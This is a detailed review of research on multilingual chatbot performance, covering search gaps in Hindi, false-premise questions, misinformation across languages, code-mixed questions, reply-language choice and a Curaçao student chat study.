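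The best evidence that the Hindi gap arises in the search is that it disappears when search is turned off. Without search, GPT-5 answered about 58% of the English questions correctly and about 60% of the Hindi ones. With search, it reached 88.6% in English but only 75.4% in Hindi, so searching helped about half as much in Hindi. The two sets of questions were different, so the comparison is not exact.

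Suzgun and colleagues suspect that chatbots often answer Hindi questions from English pages. The chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other site for Hindi questions, but it made up only 3.1% of citations, which is weak evidence of how many cited pages were in English overall. Pages with different details also caused about the same proportion of errors in French (39.5%) as in Hindi (38.5%), even though Hindi had nearly twice as many errors. English substitutes are therefore unlikely to fully explain Hindi's higher error count. Search engines may also index Hindi pages poorly or fail to match different spellings of Indian names.

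*Faux Polyglot* (Sharma, Murray and Xiao, 2025) suggests that models turn to English mainly when they lack pages in the user's language. The study created 170 documents in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi about a fictional festival and a fictional war, so no model could have learned the answers in training. The search systems preferred documents in the language of the query 68% of the time in their top ten results, and the language models also favoured that language in their answers. When no document in the user's language was available, the models favoured high-resource languages. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and the documents contained translated versions of the same facts, which makes the choice much simpler than on the real web.

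The user's location matters too, because search engines adjust their results to it. Suzgun and colleagues sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages than a user in Delhi would get. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) separated language from location by asking Google the same health questions in two languages from within the same country. When the questions were in the local language instead of English, the share of local sources in Google's AI summaries rose substantially, to 57.5% in Japan and 36.4% in South Korea.

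A chatbot may also cite no sources at all. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental health questions in seven languages, ChatGPT averaged 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana, and cited none in 33% of its Twi answers. A shortage of text cannot fully explain this, because ChatGPT also cited none in 23% of its answers in Japanese, which has plenty of text. Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in all seven languages, so the problem depends heavily on how a company builds its product.

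### Questions that contain a mistake

People misremember the news and may misunderstand parts of stories they read in a second language. To test how chatbots handle such errors, Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions from the English service and added a sixth option for rejecting the question. One altered question asked for the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr., who had supposedly died at 84. It was his father who had died. GPT-5 answered "Jesse Louis Jackson" without pointing out the mistake.

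The four chatbots scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. When a question contained a false detail, Grok 4 scored 70%, Gemini 3 Pro 55%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 19%. Guessing would score about 17%. A chatbot could notice the false detail and still choose the wrong option. Claude flagged 78% of the false details and Grok 59%, although Grok gave more correct answers. Claude's warnings are probably more useful to a user than these scores imply, because they show that something in the question needs checking.

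This test used 100 English-language questions per model over four days, so it cannot show whether chatbots correct a false detail less often in Hindi or Arabic.

### False claims in seven languages

NewsGuard is a company that rates news sites and sells its data to AI developers. For *AI's Multilingual Failure* (2025), its analysts tested ten chatbots, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, on claims the analysts knew to be false. The failure rate was 55% in Russian, 51% in Chinese, 48% in Spanish, 43% in English and German, 39% in Italian and 34% in French.

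This order does not follow the amount of text in each language, since French and Italian did better than English. NewsGuard explains it by saying that chatbots repeat whatever is most widely available in a language, and that state media supply much of what is available in Russian and Chinese. The failure rates alone cannot confirm this explanation. They also combine two outcomes, because NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) counts a response as a failure if it contains a false claim or if the chatbot does not answer. A chatbot that declined to answer more often in Russian would have a higher failure rate in that language even if it made false claims no more often.

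A newer NewsGuard audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), counts false information separately and looks at the sources. It tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that favour China. When asked questions like those of ordinary users, the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. One claim was that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Mistral's chatbot rejected it in English, but confirmed it in Mandarin and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency.

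The results for single chatbots are much less certain, because each rests on 20 answers per language. Meta's chatbot had the largest proportional rise, from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin, or from two answers to five. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's chatbot did worse in English. The subject made a bigger difference than the language. The chatbots repeated 35% of claims about Taiwan and 20% of claims about the West.

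The audit also does not show whether the false claims came from web search or from training. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. According to Lin and Blachez, the same study found that almost a quarter of the material on Chinese leaders and institutions in one widely used training dataset overlapped substantially with state media phrasing. A model trained on such text could repeat it without searching the web.

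NPR ran its own English-only test with NewsGuard in July 2026. Six chatbots corrected false claims spread by China, Iran and Russia about three-quarters of the time, and they failed less often than the first page of results from a search engine. Searching across languages can be an advantage. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist, told NPR that a chatbot had found and summarised a Turkish page for him, the only page that had debunked a particular conspiracy theory.

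### One war in Persian and English

In March 2026, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared chatbots' answers in two languages to questions about antisemitism and the war with Iran that the United States and Israel had begun on 28 February. Its report, *Lost in Translation*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1, repeating each prompt ten times in each language. ADL reports eight prompts and 800 answers, but eight prompts would produce only 640. Ten would produce 800, and one of the report's tables refers to a tenth prompt.

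Many of the Persian answers did not mention that a war was going on. In its English answers, Claude gave the date of the first strikes and the number of American dead. In Persian, it stated in one answer that there was officially no direct war but described the war in another. ChatGPT supplied nearly 300 links in English and none in Persian. ADL does not know the reason, but the omissions and the missing links would both make sense if the chatbots often skipped the web search in Persian and answered from training data that ended before the war.

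ADL also found that the Persian answers were less likely to call something antisemitic. One prompt used a derogatory adjective, roughly "Jewlike", that is common in everyday Persian. Gemini identified it as an antisemitic trope when answering in English, but its Persian answers mostly discussed national interests and strategy.

This second finding is harder to assess. ADL gives examples instead of counts, and it applies what it calls a Western framework for identifying antisemitism. The analysts read the Persian answers in Gemini's translation. A native speaker checked a random sample of 20 and some key passages, but part of the softer wording could still come from the translation. ADL also wrote the prompts to resemble those of a user who might believe conspiracy theories. Such prompts can reveal a weakness, but they provide little evidence of how often a Persian speaker with an ordinary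 question would encounter it. The omission of the war is firmer evidence, because identifying it requires no judgement about tone.

### Different answers that may both be right

A model's answers to questions with no single correct answer may vary with the prompt language. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave psychological tests in English and Chinese to GPT-4 and to ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu. Both models' answers put more weight on the group and on a person's circumstances in Chinese, and more on the individual and on personality in English.

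Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, describes a task in which models estimated the chance that two fighting kindergarteners would become lovers as adults, and gave higher estimates in Chinese than in English. In a more practical example from MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, GPT recommended an insurance slogan about the customer's own peace of mind when asked in English and one about the family's future when asked in Chinese.

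Neither slogan is wrong, but a firm that asks in English how to sell insurance in China might get the less suitable one. As a simple remedy, the researchers told the model in English that it was an average person born and living in China, and its answers moved towards those it gave in Chinese.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute that the effect is general. Lu and colleagues ran each task 100 times per language, but a task contained only 4 to 12 items, and repeating the same few items does not show that other items would give the same result. Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 items for each of four experiments and tried them on eight newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Prompt language had no consistent effect. It changed the answers of two or three models in some experiments, but it changed no model's answers in the test of logic.

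Sun and Wang could not repeat the experiments exactly because Lu and colleagues had not released their items. They also made the models justify each answer, which may have changed the answers. In one experiment, they told the models in both languages to respond as an average Chinese person. Lu and colleagues' findings suggest that this instruction shrinks the difference between English and Chinese. The other three experiments did not have this problem and still found little difference, so the effect is probably weaker in newer models than in GPT-4. None of the four experiments tested the advertising slogans.

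## Questions that mix two languages

Bilingual people often use two languages in one question. A mother in Delhi may know the word "paracetamol" from an English packet and use it in a Hindi sentence. People may do this more or less often with chatbots, but when they do, the model has to interpret the mixture and choose a language for its reply.

### One question written four ways

Suppose the mother asks how often she can give her child the medicine. She could write:

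- in English: "How often can I give a child paracetamol for a fever?"
- in Hindi: "बुखार में बच्चे को कितनी बार पैरासिटामोल दे सकते हैं?"
- in a mixture: "Fever में बच्चे को कितनी बार paracetamol दे सकते हैं?"
- in the same mixture, typed in Latin letters: "Fever mein bachche ko kitni baar paracetamol de sakte hain?"

The English version is the easiest for most models. In the Hindi version, the drug's name is spelled by sound in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, so the model has to connect पैरासिटामोल with "paracetamol", the spelling in most of its training text about the drug.

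The mother's question follows Hindi grammar but has two medical words in English. Those words are in the form most familiar to the model, but it still needs the Hindi to work out what she is asking. It also has to choose whether to reply in Hindi or English.

Hindi has no standard spelling in Latin letters, so the mother could type बच्चे ("child") as "bachche", "bacche" or "bache". People often shorten में ("in") to "me" and बार ("times") to "bar", which are also English words.

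Mixing languages also changes the number of tokens a text needs. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compares Hindi and English versions of the same sentences. It also compares social media posts in Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English, in Latin letters) with their English translations. The table shows how many tokens Hindi and Hinglish need for content that takes 100 tokens in English. Sarvam is an Indian AI company.

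| Tokenizer | Hindi in Devanagari | Hinglish in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 478 | 136 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 157 | 128 |
| Sarvam-105B | 131 | 120 |
| Sarvam-1 | 114 | 149 |

With GPT-4, typing Hindi in Latin letters avoided most of the extra tokens the language needed, but that advantage has largely gone. When Arimbur and colleagues compared the same Hindi text in both scripts, the Latin version took 60% fewer tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer but 8% more with GPT-4o's. Latin letters can also take more tokens with tokenizers built for Indian scripts. With the one described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), Hindi took 1.66 times as many tokens in Latin letters as in Devanagari, and Tamil took 2.58 times as many as in its own script. Those figures come from text that software converted by fixed rules, so people's own spellings may give different results.

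### How much accuracy models lose

*Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeMixQA, a benchmark of mixed-language questions. It is based on 1,000 short factual questions in English, such as when a particular Algerian artist was born. GPT-5.2 then mixed the English with each of 12 other languages, including Spanish, Korean and Toba Batak, a language of Indonesia. Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu also have versions in Latin letters, for a total of 16 versions.

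GPT-5.2 rewrote every question in four ways: swapping words and phrases at random, mixing the languages as naturally as it could, inserting words from the other language into English grammar, and inserting English words into the other language's grammar. Speakers of each language then rated a sample of 100 questions for how natural they sounded and how well they kept the original meaning.

Winata and colleagues report that mixing languages lowered models' scores by about 11% on average, relative to their English scores. GPT-4.1, the only commercial model in the test, fell from 40.1 to 36.8 (8%), and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 28.3 to 22.2 (21%). Qwen3-4B's score barely changed, but it was only 8.4 in English and so had little room to fall.

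CodeMixQA compares mixed-language questions only with English ones. It has no version of the questions entirely in Hindi or Korean, so it cannot show whether a Hindi speaker would do better by avoiding English words. Some of the 11% may be the usual gap between English and other languages.

### Does denser mixing help?

Winata and colleagues also found that models lost less when the mixing was denser. They measured density with the *code-mixing index*. For one sentence, this is the number of words outside its main language plus the number of switches between languages, divided by the total number of words:

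index = (words outside the main language + switches) ÷ all words

The mother's mixed question has ten words. Two are in English, and the language changes three times, so its index is (2 + 3) ÷ 10 = 0.5. A version with English grammar, "How often can I give a बच्चा paracetamol for बुखार?", also has ten words, two of them outside the main language, and three switches. Its index is also 0.5, although the first question is mostly Hindi and the second mostly English. A higher index therefore means more mixing, but not necessarily more English.

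The finding depends largely on the questions with English grammar. In most language pairs, these questions had the highest index, and models scored highest on them. The average score was 14.9, compared with 14.4 for questions with the other language's grammar. Either the denser mixing or the English grammar could explain the difference.

Some of the Indian languages help to separate the effect of grammar from that of density. In Marathi and Urdu, questions with English grammar were less densely mixed than those with Marathi or Urdu grammar, but in the original scripts models scored higher on them, by 0.8 points in Marathi and 1.1 in Urdu. This suggests that grammar mattered more than density. In Hindi, questions with English grammar were also less densely mixed, with an index of 0.35 against 0.54 for those with Hindi grammar, but models scored about half a point lower on them. These differences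 are small and inconsistent, so there is little reason to think that switching languages more often would help anyone get a better answer.

The raters' preferences conflict with the models' scores. Raters gave questions with English grammar 2.99 out of 5 for naturalness and questions with the other language's grammar 3.88. For French, the ratings were 1.09 and 3.22. A Spanish speaker objected to phrases such as "In which año did", which mix the two grammars. A benchmark made of the questions that models answer best would therefore contain many that bilingual people are unlikely to write. Hindi was an exception, because questions with Hindi grammar did better on both measures.

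### Why English words help and foreign words hurt

Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Mix*, tested language mixing in both directions and included the single-language versions of the questions, which CodeMixQA lacks. They took questions from three existing tests of reading, knowledge and reasoning. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to replace nouns in the English questions with Arabic, Chinese, French or German ones, and to put English nouns into the questions in those languages. Eight models then answered the questions. The table shows the percentage of questions that four of the models answered correctly in English and Arabic.

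| Model | English | English with Arabic nouns | Arabic | Arabic with English nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 70 | 66 | 61 | 66 |
| Qwen 72B | 69 | 65 | 63 | 66 |
| Llama 8B | 59 | 48 | 38 | 44 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 47 | 35 | 48 |

Every model scored lower on English questions when they contained foreign nouns, but the same models scored higher on Arabic questions when they contained English nouns. Mistral, the weakest in Arabic, gained the most. Across all four languages and eight models, adding English lowered a score only once, by one point.

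Much of this asymmetry arises because the models are better at English. The models scored between their pure English and pure Arabic results on each mixed version, as expected if each English word made a question a little easier.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because the asymmetry also appears when a model is about equally good at both languages. Qwen 72B scored 69% in English and 68% in French. Its score stayed at 68% on French questions with English nouns but fell to 65% on English questions with French nouns. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that foreign words disrupt sentence structure, and they found similar losses when words were swapped at random without regard to grammar. That alone does not explain the asymmetry, because English nouns should disrupt a French sentence too.

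Training text may account for the rest. People writing in French, Arabic or Hindi often use English words, especially for technical subjects, while people writing in English less often use Arabic nouns. Training text would then contain far more examples of the first kind of mixture. Translation may also play a part, because the tests were written in English and putting English nouns back into the translated versions could undo some errors.

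For the mother in Delhi, this suggests that writing "fever" and "paracetamol" in English is unlikely to hurt and may help if her assistant is weak in Hindi. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the effect should be smaller in newer ones that are nearly as good in Hindi as in English.

Warning a model that a question mixes languages is not a reliable fix. With this warning, Qwen 72B did slightly better on the mixed questions than it had on plain English ones, but Llama 70B's score on English questions with Chinese nouns fell from 67% to 50%.

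### Indian languages in Latin letters

CodeMixQA shows no consistent effect of script on models' scores. GPT-4.1 scored 37.4 on the Hindi-English questions in either script. GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 23.1 to 18.4 when the Marathi questions were in Latin letters, while Llama 3.3's score on the Bengali questions rose from 15.8 to 17.4 with the same change.

Results are less reassuring for messages that people typed themselves. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and carers had sent to an Indian maternal health organisation. In the sample, 702 of the 860 Hindi messages were in Latin letters. The models had to label each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too unclear to judge.

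One woman asked in Latin letters what she should and should not do in the eighth month of pregnancy: "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye". GPT-4o labelled this too unclear to judge, although it recognised a similar question in Marathi script as a routine request for advice. Across the sample, four of the best models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled 25.2% of non-emergencies as unclear when the messages were in Latin letters, compared with 12.8% when they were in Indian scripts.

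The four models made the most dangerous mistake, dismissing an emergency as a non-emergency, less often when questions were in Latin letters (15.3% of emergencies) than in Indian scripts (21.2%). With Latin letters, they called more emergencies unclear instead, which is safer only if the user is promptly asked for details and answers.

Women who type in Latin letters may also ask about different things. To control for this, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 453 English health prompts into six languages, in both Latin letters and each language's own script. Models scored 5.4 points lower on average when the same prompts were in Latin letters. When GPT-4o converted the women's real messages from Latin letters to Indian scripts, Qwen3-80B's score rose from 70.5 to 78.0, close to its score on messages originally written in those scripts.

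The choice of languages may explain why CodeMixQA found no such pattern. The largest gaps in the WhatsApp messages were in Nepali, Kannada and Telugu, none of which is in CodeMixQA. Most errors in Telugu came from failing to understand the message, whereas in Hindi the model usually seemed to understand it but still chose the wrong label. CodeMixQA's questions also contain English words that may help a model follow the rest.

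Converting every message may not help. When Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o convert all the messages and reason step by step, the share of emergencies it caught in Latin-letter messages fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. When they had it do this only for messages it had first called unclear, the share rose to 69.3%.

### Searching with a mixed question

An assistant can understand a mixed-language question and still fail to answer it if it has to search for the answer. In *Code-Switching Information Retrieval*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) rewrote English search queries by hand as mixtures of English with Chinese or Japanese, but left the documents in English. They scored each search system from 0 to 100 by how many relevant documents it put near the top of its first ten results. The table gives the scores for Chinese-English queries on two collections, one of arguments on debate topics and one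 of research on COVID-19.

| Search system | Arguments, English query | Arguments, mixed query | COVID-19, English query | COVID-19, mixed query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 60.3 | 37.7 | 55.6 | 46.4 |
| e5-large-v2 | 42.5 | 22.9 | 66.6 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 75.8 | 68.6 | 94.7 | 89.7 |

BM25 looks for documents that contain the words in the query. If someone replaces "vaccine" with the Chinese word, an English page about vaccines loses a match.

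The other two systems use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Each system converts the query and the documents into embeddings and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. A mixed query should get nearly the same embedding as the English original. With e5-large-v2, which was built mainly for English, the mixed queries formed a separate cluster from the originals. With a smaller version of Qwen3-Embedding, which was trained on many languages, the two groups overlapped much more.

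These tests had only about 50 queries per collection, and all the documents were in English, which favours English queries. An assistant may also rewrite a mixed question in one language before it searches, which could avoid much of the loss. If it searches with the user's exact words, a mixed question makes the right page harder to find. Chatbots asked about the day's news failed most often at this step.

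### Which language the reply comes in

Most people who mix languages don't say which one they want the reply in, so the model has to infer it. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) looked at 335 real conversations that mixed Korean and English. Users named a reply language in only 45 of them, and many of those were requests for translation.

A language model usually has no separate step for choosing a language. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a reply that begins in Korean will most likely continue in Korean. Oh and colleagues found that models rarely switched to the right language after starting in the wrong one.

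Bilingual speakers were asked which language they would expect in reply to a mixed question. For a single sentence, they generally expected the matrix language, the one that supplies the sentence's grammar, so an English question with a few Korean nouns should get an English answer.

Models often replied in Korean to English questions with Korean words inserted. GPT-5.1 replied in English to 24% of these questions and Gemini 3 Pro to 22%. GPT-5.1 did even worse on English questions with Chinese words, replying in English to just 9%. When the question was in Korean with English words inserted, models replied in Korean over 99% of the time. The models therefore tended to reply in the language other than English, despite the large amount of English in their training text.

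Two superficial features of the prompt predicted the choice. The more Korean characters a question contained, the more likely a Korean reply was. The language of the last word also mattered, whatever its role in the sentence. An English question that ended with the Korean word for "exercise" was more likely to get a Korean answer than one that ended in English. If the same holds for Hindi, the mother would probably get a Hindi reply to "How often can I give a बच्चा paracetamol for बुखार?" even though the sentence is basically English. The script of her question in Latin letters gives the model no such clue.

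Requests about a text are harder to judge. Someone who asks in Korean for a summary of an English article probably wants it in Korean, but someone who asks in Korean for corrections to an English email wants the email back in English. The models replied in the expected language in only 58% to 68% of these cases.

For more than 92% of the single-sentence questions, the people who rated these mismatches said that a reply in the wrong language would make them specify a language next time or reject the answer and ask again. Such a reply is a nuisance for someone fluent in both languages, but someone who knows only a few words of Korean may be unable to read it.

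Models nearly always used the right language when the prompt named it, so a user can usually fix the problem by adding "answer in English". A general rule was less reliable. When Oh and colleagues told models to follow the matrix language (the one that supplies the sentence's grammar), Gemini 3 Pro's success rate on English questions with Korean words rose from 22% to 97%, but Qwen 2.5's fell from 75% to 26%.

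### Fitting the reply to the person

The matrix language of a question may still be the wrong language for the answer. An English speaker learning Korean might be able to ask a short question in Korean but not follow a long answer. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether models adapt to this.

GPT-5.4 mini wrote test conversations for imaginary users whose first language was Korean or English and whose command of the other was limited, sufficient for work, or native. The conversations indicated each user's language background indirectly, for example by showing the user struggling with an idiom. Each ended with a question that mixed the two languages. A reply passed if its main language was the user's first language or, for users at native level in both, the main language of the question.

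The models mostly replied in the main language of the question, regardless of the user's language ability. EXAONE 3.5, a small Korean model, gave a suitable reply only 2% of the time when an English speaker with limited Korean asked a mainly Korean question. Its overall pass rate was about 64%, slightly below the roughly 67% a model would get by always copying the question's main language. Such a model would pass every time for users at native level, who made up a third of the total, and about half the time for everyone else.

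GPT-5.6 Terra, a larger and newer model, did no better by itself. It passed 63.2% of the time when it had to work out the user's background and then apply the rule, and 78.2% of the time when Jang and colleagues told it the background. Working out the background was therefore a large part of the problem, but not all of it. Training on this task raised two small models' pass rates to 85% and 87% with users they had not seen before.

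To check whether the rule behind the pass rate matches what people find suitable, Jang and colleagues surveyed 25 Korean-English speakers, all with Korean as their first language. Participants saw a user profile, a question and four possible replies, and chose up to two that seemed suitable. Two of the four replies always met the rule. The participants' choices agreed with the rule 70.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

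Agreement was 81.4% for users with limited command of the second language but only 61.4% for users with native-level command of both. When someone can read either language easily, there may be no correct choice to predict. The participants were also choosing for imaginary people and might have chosen differently for themselves.

Some people would prefer a reply that mixes languages too. *Multilingual Conversational AI for Financial Assistance* (2025) describes a Microsoft Research experiment in which multilingual users rated chatbots that mixed languages as more natural than those that used only one. In one successful approach, the chatbot mixed in a little of the second language and continued only if the user did the same.

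In training, Jang and colleagues rewarded models for the language of the reply, with the highest reward for a suitable mixture, but not for correct or helpful content. A reply to the mother in perfect Hinglish could earn the highest reward even if it gave the wrong dose. Developers who train for natural-sounding language would need to score the content separately to make sure it doesn't get worse.

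### Mixed sentences that nobody wrote

Most of these studies depend on mixed-language text that language models generated. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions in CodeMixQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those in *Lost in the Mix*, and GPT-4o wrote the single-sentence questions about reply language. In *MuBench*, Han and colleagues created mixed versions by randomly replacing whole parts of a test item, so a question might be in one language and its answer options in another. They found that larger models did not necessarily perform better on these items, but few people would send a chatbot a question mixed in this way.

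Generated questions can make a test too hard if they change the original meaning. The Toba Batak questions in CodeMixQA scored at most 2.71 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning. GPT-4.1 also had its lowest score, 33.6, in Toba Batak, probably partly because some questions had changed in meaning. Only one speaker rated the questions, as in most of the languages, so the size of this problem is uncertain.

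Using GPT-5.2 to write mixed-language questions can also make a test too easy. The Hindi rater noted that people usually type such questions in Latin letters, while GPT-5.2 often produced polished sentences in Devanagari. Even its Latin versions are unlikely to include many informal spellings like "krna chaiye".

People also choose which words to switch. The mother writes "paracetamol" in English because that is the word on the packet, and models handle that word well. A program that replaces nouns without such a reason will sometimes switch words that no bilingual speaker would. The Korean rater found examples such as "patch 노트", which splits the set phrase "patch note" between two languages.

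A better test would start with mixed-language messages from real users and have bilingual people rewrite each one, once entirely in English and once entirely in the other language. Comparing a model's answers to all three versions would show how much the mixing itself worsens the answers, without relying on machine-generated examples of how people mix languages.

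## Which language students on Curaçao and Aruba used with a chatbot

Students on the Caribbean islands of Curaçao and Aruba live with Dutch, English, Spanish and a local creole, which is called Papiamentu on Curaçao and Papiamento on Aruba. The two sound nearly the same but follow different spelling rules, and "Papiamentu/o" covers both. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) recorded which of these four languages 42 university students chose when they chatted with an AI model. They preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses before collecting any data.

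In Curaçao's 2023 census, Papiamentu was the main language at home for 78.8%, Spanish for 8.4%, Dutch for 7.9% and English for 3.8%. Dutch is the language of government and secondary schools, and the universities teach in Dutch and English. Of these four languages, Papiamentu/o has the least text for AI models to learn from. It has between 250,000 and 350,000 speakers, who write it in two different ways, and Google Translate added Papiamentu only in 2024.

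Of the 42 students, 73.8% mainly spoke Papiamentu/o with their families and 83.3% with their friends, while 59.5% mainly used Dutch at university. But 66.7% mainly used English with AI. Few can have mainly spoken English at home, because at most 26.2% mainly spoke English, Dutch or Spanish there.

### Two five-minute chats

Each student exchanged typed messages with a chatbot for five minutes about university and then for five minutes about local food and customs, and took a survey after each chat. The first chat opened with a question about what job the student wanted after graduating. The chatbot's first message was in English both times, but the researchers had told the students that it had no information about which language they preferred. The students could write in any language and switch at any time.

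The chatbot had a standing instruction, which the students did not see, to identify the language of each new message and reply entirely in it. Bush and colleagues added this instruction because Oh and colleagues had found that models often choose the wrong language to reply in. Eighteen students chatted with GPT-5.5 and 24 with Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta.

Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then labelled the main language of every message and marked the messages that mixed languages. The researchers checked and corrected these labels. They counted a switch whenever a student's message had a different main language from the student's previous one. They grouped Papiamentu and Papiamento into one category because many messages were too short to show which island's spelling they followed.

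### More Papiamentu/o when the subject was food

The table shows the average percentage of a student's messages in each pair of languages. The remaining messages were mixed, empty or in another language.

| Students | Dutch or English: university | Dutch or English: food | Papiamentu/o or Spanish: university | Papiamentu/o or Spanish: food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 42 | 78.1 | 67.4 | 14.9 | 23.6 |
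| 18 with GPT-5.5 | 91.9 | 71.9 | 2.8 | 22.4 |
| 24 with Llama 4 Maverick | 67.7 | 64.0 | 23.9 | 24.5 |

English was the most common language in both the conversation about university and the one about food. Papiamentu/o and Spanish made up about 15% of messages about university and 24% of those about food, a rise that Bush and colleagues had predicted. Nearly all of this rise came from the students who used GPT-5.5.

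The students switched languages less than the researchers had expected. In the university chat, 28% of the GPT-5.5 group and 54% of the Llama group changed language at least once. In the food chat, the figures were 67% and 42%. Each student sent an average of five to seven messages, so there were few chances to switch.

Only 13 of the students' 479 messages contained more than one language, and the share ranged from 1.6% to 3.2% depending on the group and topic. Twelve of the 13 combined English with another language. In the other, a student who hoped to teach wrote in Papiamentu but used the Dutch words for "policy" and "education inspection".

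These percentages depend on what counts as mixing. Another student wrote a Dutch sentence about eating *bonchi*, the Papiamentu word for beans, and the researchers labelled it as Dutch. A count that included sentences with a single word from another language would find more mixing, especially in a conversation about local food.

### Topic, order and chance

The rise in Papiamentu/o and Spanish may be due to chance. If the second chat had no effect on language, a change at least this large would still occur about 8% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. The evidence for the fall in Dutch and English seems stronger, at 2.8%. But Bush and colleagues tested both changes, which raises the odds that at least one would fall below 5% by chance. Their correction for this doubles the smaller probability to 5.6%, so neither change meets the 5% threshold in the full sample.

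The changes in the GPT-5.5 group do remain statistically significant after correction, but they come from very few people. The reported statistics imply that about eight of the 18 students raised their share of Papiamentu/o and Spanish and that none lowered it. The difference between the two groups may also be unrelated to the models. Students used whichever model was available at their session, and the researchers recruited them in university seminars, so each group may have included whole classes with their own habits.

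Every student also discussed university first and food second. By the second chat, they had seen the chatbot reply in whatever language they used, and some may have felt freer to try Papiamentu/o regardless of the topic. If half the students had started with food, the researchers could have separated the effect of the topic from that of practice.

Another 22 students started the first chat but did not finish the study. If some of them quit because the replies in Papiamentu/o were poor, the results understate how much students tried to use the language.

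Bush and colleagues also tested 20 international students at a medical school on Curaçao that teaches in English, all of whom used GPT-5.5. English fell from 99.0% of their messages about university to 87.1% of those about food, where some wrote in Urdu, Punjabi or Spanish. This drop easily remains significant after the correction, so something probably did change between the two chats. But these students had the same topics in the same order, so practice could again explain the drop.

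Topic is still a plausible cause, because bilingual people choose languages by subject and mood. *A Survey of Code-switching* (2023) describes a study of 430,000 tweets by Hindi-English bilinguals, who preferred Hindi when expressing negative feelings.

### Why most switches followed a question

Between 89% and 97% of the students' language switches came just after the chatbot had asked a new question. This doesn't show that questions prompt students to switch, because the chatbot was instructed to ask a question in almost every message. If 95% of its messages contain a question, about 95% of switches will follow one even if questions have no effect.

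Testing whether the chatbot's questions affect how often students switch languages would require comparing switches after messages with and without a question. This chatbot sent too few messages without a question for that comparison. Two reviewers agreed closely about which switches followed a question, but their agreement isn't evidence of whether the question caused the switch.

### What an English greeting can do

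Different parts of one tool can be in different languages. In this study, the consent form and surveys were available in all four languages, but the chatbot's opening message was only in English. A company has to translate an assistant's interface separately from training its model, so menus and warnings may not be available in all 201 languages that a model such as Qwen3.5 supports.

A chatbot's opening message can influence which language people choose. People tend to answer in the language they are addressed in, and they may do the same with a chatbot. They may also take an English greeting as a sign that the chatbot works best in English.

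One exchange in the study suggests how strong this pull can be. A student who was asked about beans answered in English, the chatbot replied in Dutch despite its instructions, and the student then switched to Dutch.

Bush and colleagues acknowledge that the English opening probably raised the share of English in both chats, and they say the most important follow-up is to vary the opening language. The English opening may also have affected the survey, because students reported which language they usually used with AI only after two chats that had begun in English.

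All of these students could understand the greeting, so it could do little more than nudge them towards English. An English greeting could have a much larger effect on someone like the Somali-speaking parent in Minneapolis, who might conclude that the tool is only for people who know English.

Neither this study nor the older experiments with chatbots that mix languages isolated the effect of interface language, so they cannot show how large it is. To measure it, researchers would have to give people the same model and task and change only the language of the menus, notices or greeting.

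### Switching back to English

A chatbot can also steer people by continuing to reply in a language they have stopped using. Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026), in *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, tested this with 182 English conversations and their translations into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. They changed the language of the user's last message and checked which language the model replied in. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model replied in the new language.

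| Model | From English to another language | From another language to English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6 | 95.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.3 | 51.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.1 | 7.7 |
| Command R+ | 89.3 | 0.8 |

All five models usually replied in the new language when a user switched from English, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ almost never did when a user switched to English. Claude completed about as many tasks correctly after a switch to English as when the whole conversation was in the other language, so it evidently processed the English message correctly but kept replying in the earlier language.

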